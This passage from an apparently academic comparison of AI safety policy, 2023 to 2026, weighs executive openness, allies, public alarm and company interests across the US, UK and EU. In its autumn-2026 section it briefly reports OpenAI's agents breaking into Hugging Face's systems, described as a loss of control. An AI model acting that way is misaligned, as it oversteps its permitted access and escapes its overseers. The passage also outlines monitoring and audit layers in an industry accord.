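The main difference was how many people had to agree. Biden could sign an order once his staff had finished it. A bill needed majorities in two chambers controlled by different parties, and in practice 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. The House also spent three weeks of October 2023 without a speaker. This supports the view that executives mattered most, but it is evidence both that the president was willing to act and that he could act without asking many others. Herbert Kitschelt distinguished the ability to carry out policy from openness, and the contrast with Congress fits that distinction.

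The comparison is slightly unfair to Congress. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to require licences, which the White House didn't do either. Biden's staff went no further than a reporting requirement, which was much easier to achieve and still relied on a law passed by an earlier Congress. But the advocates' allies in Congress did not secure even a reporting law, so the harder goal can't explain the whole difference.

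### The European Union's late bargaining

The European Union passed a binding AI law, which Washington and London did not, and it had no leader who championed the subject as Sunak did. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate risky uses of AI. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament added duties for developers of the general-purpose models behind such products. In November 2023, weeks before the final talks, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of these duties.

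Negotiators nevertheless agreed on binding duties in December. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The 10^25 threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 was above the European threshold but well below the American one.

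Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, writes in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that safety advocates' main aim had been to get general-purpose models into the Act. When the whole bill seemed likely to fail, they ended up defending it alongside a broad coalition of civil society groups with other aims. He thinks this hurt them later, because industry and parties on the right came to associate the advocates with everything in the Act that they disliked.

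The European case weakens the explanations based on elite division and company interests. Elite division was stronger there than in Washington or London, but it endangered the rules on general-purpose models instead of helping them. If company interests had decided the matter, France's support for its own AI firms should have had more effect than it did. The Act's supporters also had an advantage that the table doesn't record. Their bill was already close to completion when the alarm came, so they only had to add to it, while American senators had to start from nothing. This fits John Kingdon's point that a policy window helps people who have a proposal ready.

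### First encounters with AI

Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* also makes the best case for the importance of allies. It argues that the successes of 2023 came from shaping leaders' first encounters with AI. Politicians knew they understood little about the technology, and few people could explain it to them. Safety advocates gave them sound information from leading experts, along with a warning about how badly things could go. Politicians who accepted the information tended to accept the warning too. Leicht's main example is Sunak, whose repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates led, he writes, to the summit and the British institute.

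This answers the objection that the same allies had achieved little before ChatGPT. They had an explanation to offer all along, but leaders did not want it until ChatGPT became popular and made them feel ignorant. On Leicht's account, neither the allies nor the alarm would have been enough alone. He says the effect wore off because by 2025 politicians knew more about AI, though less than they believed, and had come to see advocates as ordinary lobbyists. An aide could quickly find out which side an expert had taken in the dispute over SB 1047, California's AI safety bill.

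Leicht's argument about first impressions fits London better than Washington. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, and Sunak had few settled views on the subject. But Leicht does not say which meetings changed Sunak's mind, and the think tanks presented at No. 10 only after he had announced the summit. In Washington, the people who shaped the first encounters mostly had other worries, such as cloned voices, and Biden's order gave a lot of attention to fraud and fake content. This partly supports Leicht's argument, but it also means that safety advocates did not make the first impression on the president.

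### After the leaders changed

Leaders with different priorities took office in both countries while most of the advocates' network stayed in place, which provides another test of how much allies could do.

Keir Starmer's ministers agreed on the government's commitment to AI at a cabinet meeting in November 2024, after a difficult autumn of budget cuts, according to the New Statesman. Their guest was Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak about existential danger. Two months later they published an AI Opportunities Action Plan, which presented the technology as critical to economic growth. Shearer and Davies (2026) describe the government's early manner as both bullish and deferential, and quote the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, calling for "a sense of humility" in dealing with technology companies. Labour had promised in its election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the most powerful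 models, but by the summer of 2026 the government's AI institute still depended on developers' cooperation.

A well-connected expert with direct access to the cabinet therefore did not guarantee a government focused on safety. What the new ministers wanted from AI mattered more. Yet they kept the institute, renaming it the AI Security Institute. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) trace its work through several Conservative and Labour governments up to Andy Burnham's arrival as prime minister in July 2026. They value the institute because it gives Britain access to American models, which would appeal even to a minister who had never worried about extinction. Cavanaugh was a fellow at GovAI, so his praise is not entirely disinterested.

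The change was much sharper in Washington. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day, and three days later he signed another that told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." In June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* describes a July plan in which the administration promised to get rid of "red tape and onerous regulation".

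The American advocates still had money, think tanks and fellows in 2025, but these didn't protect the executive order, which the president could revoke with a signature. Allies mostly outside the president's circle seem to be of little use once he has decided. British advocates had a body that employed staff, had a budget and was useful to other ministers. Abolishing it was harder than revoking the American order.

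Jess Whittlestone had advised British officials before Bletchley and knew the network firsthand. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, she lists possible reasons for the decline in interest: changes of government, more urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI. She does not list a loss of allies. Leicht's December 2024 piece puts more of the blame on the advocates, who in his view had failed to protect their gains from party politics.

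### A reluctant administration in the spring of 2026

Events in 2026 are a hard test for the theory, because an administration that had dismissed AI safety began asking companies for early access to their models.

The change followed Anthropic's April release of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, written by lawyers, describes months of reported argument between officials worried about cyberattacks and officials who wanted no government safety reviews. In late May the White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign an order, then cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who reportedly called the draft "just something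 doomers wanted".

Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. It directed the National Security Agency and other bodies to set up secret tests of models' hacking abilities, and it invited developers to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Earlier drafts reportedly set the limit at 90 days. The order ruled out any compulsory licence or approval. *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, described it as a continuation of Biden's voluntary commitments with more emphasis on security.

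This is the best evidence for elite division in any of the cases. Powerful officials disagreed, one group needed a response to a new danger, and the officials' compromise resembled something advocates had wanted for years. It also suggests that a government can adopt a voluntary version of the advocates' ideas without liking the advocates, since association with them was evidently a liability.

Some caution is needed because most of what outsiders know about the argument comes from press reports, and advocates may have had undisclosed help inside the security agencies. Anthropic had close ties to the movement, and its decision to publicise its own model's danger may have influenced officials more than any think tank could. But what changed in April was the evidence about what models could do, and it persuaded people who had rejected the same warning in 2025.

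### Alarm and Congress in the autumn of 2026

Alarm was not enough to produce binding rules in the autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a researcher left Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). There had now been an actual, though limited, loss of control, whereas ChatGPT had frightened people without anything having gone wrong.

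Members of Congress had bills ready, unlike in 2023. The Frontier Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Ted Lieu had been noncommittal when an advocate lobbied him in 2023. He and a Republican colleague were now sponsoring a bill that would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems.

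None of these bills became law that autumn. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass a similar "kill switch" bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. News (2026) reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* that his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected and proposed a committee to study the subject. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that checks prescriptions. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that by the start of October a Republican objection had also stopped an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had stalled as well.

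Elite division therefore gave the movement both sponsors and opponents within the Republican Party. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus in Congress to Trump's opposition to regulation. Trump had called the claim that AI would take over the world a "hoax", and Republicans who supported binding rules had to disagree with him openly. Hawley did so at a hearing on 30 September, where he argued that AI developers should face the same liability as other manufacturers. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests models, asked the same senators for more public information about dangerous incidents (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026).

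Even so, the alarm changed Trump's position somewhat. On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" remark, he and six technology executives signed an accord on what he had begun calling "super intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no government auditor and no common method of testing. Trump called it morally binding, and Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound.

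Trump then created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It was to consider whether laboratories should have a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In October, Clayton said people wanted to know the government was "requiring" companies to deal with harms, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. But Sacks, who had objected to the May draft, was to lead the group's study of risks, CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported. The group had 120 days to make recommendations, so the task force's value as evidence depends on what Trump does with them in 2027.

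More recently, in an exit poll at the November elections, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centres, which voters in many places also passed measures to restrict, so some of the concern was about electricity bills and land. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, ranked AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing to the Democrats. He had reason to rank it higher, since his employer, 80,000 Hours, grew out of effective altruism.

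Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* also notes that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. An unwilling president can thus resist a good deal of public alarm, though perhaps not indefinitely. Alarm may work mainly by changing who holds office, which takes years and could not have happened between March and November 2023.

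### What companies would accept

The argument that company interests mattered most rests on a pattern from 2023 to 2026. Every measure that either government obtained quickly was voluntary or applied to very few firms. Executives were present when officials settled the White House commitments and the terms of British access to models. More direct evidence came in May 2026, when Musk and Zuckerberg apparently helped stop a president from signing an order he had already scheduled. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that the companies' agreement on safety rules was superficial and fell away once power shifted towards opponents of regulation.

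That argument explains the content of the measures well, but it explains their timing and the exceptions less well. Companies also wanted good relations with government in 2022, but nobody asked them for promises then. European negotiators and Biden's lawyers imposed duties that parts of the industry had resisted. Trump signed the June order, with little changed, within days of the executives' objections.

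In September 2026, the heads of several leading companies asked for a slower pace, and Trump refused. He wrote that no industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Anthropic then offered lawmakers a draft bill. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk, as quoted in the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company may draft such a bill because its leaders are afraid, because the bill would suit the company, or both. Anthropic's support had not produced a law by the start of December. Large companies could often soften or delay a measure, but they could not make an unwilling president adopt one.

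### How far ten cases can go

Executive openness fits the differences between the cases better than any other dimension in the table. The White House acted when Congress did not. A new president undid the results even though the advocates' network remained, and in 2026 a reluctant president agreed only to voluntary measures. But the comparison has several weaknesses that limit what we can conclude from it.

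Ten cases are too few to show which condition mattered most. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and the cases cover only a handful of them. Every case in the table had allies, so allies can't explain why results differed, but nobody can show that governments would have acted without them. The table also has no case of a leader eager to act on catastrophic AI risk while the public was calm. The nearest is Boris Johnson's 2019 warning about "pink-eyed terminators", which led to no immediate policy, but one speech is weak evidence that he was eager to act. In 2023 public alarm and leaders' openness to acting rose together, and one probably caused the other. If ChatGPT alarmed the public and that alarm made leaders willing to act, it makes little sense to ask which of the two mattered more.

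The cases also influenced one another, so they are not independent, as statistical methods usually assume cases to be. Harris announced an American institute while Sunak was hosting his summit, and Trump defined his 2025 policy in opposition to Biden's.

Ratings made after the event are another problem, because it is tempting to call leaders open just because they acted. Sunak's rating has some support that doesn't depend on the results, such as his questions to the chief executives in May and his decision to give up a close official to the Taskforce. Trump is much harder to rate. Someone who looked only at the accord and the task force might say he was open in September 2026, while someone who read his posts would not. Whether openness or alarm explains the accord depends on which rating is used.

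Finally, several people belong in more than one column. Hassabis signed the extinction statement and runs an AI company, so his briefing of Sunak is equally good evidence for the influence of allies and of company interests. Matt Clifford spoke for the prime minister while urging effective altruists to join the government. Ben Buchanan came from CSET, which depended on Open Philanthropy's money, and then advised President Biden, who signed the order. The order's provisions on loss of control are a success for allies if Buchanan counts as one, but a result of executive openness if he counts as one of the president's staff. Drafts and internal emails from the summer of 2023 might show where those provisions came from, but the White House has not published them.
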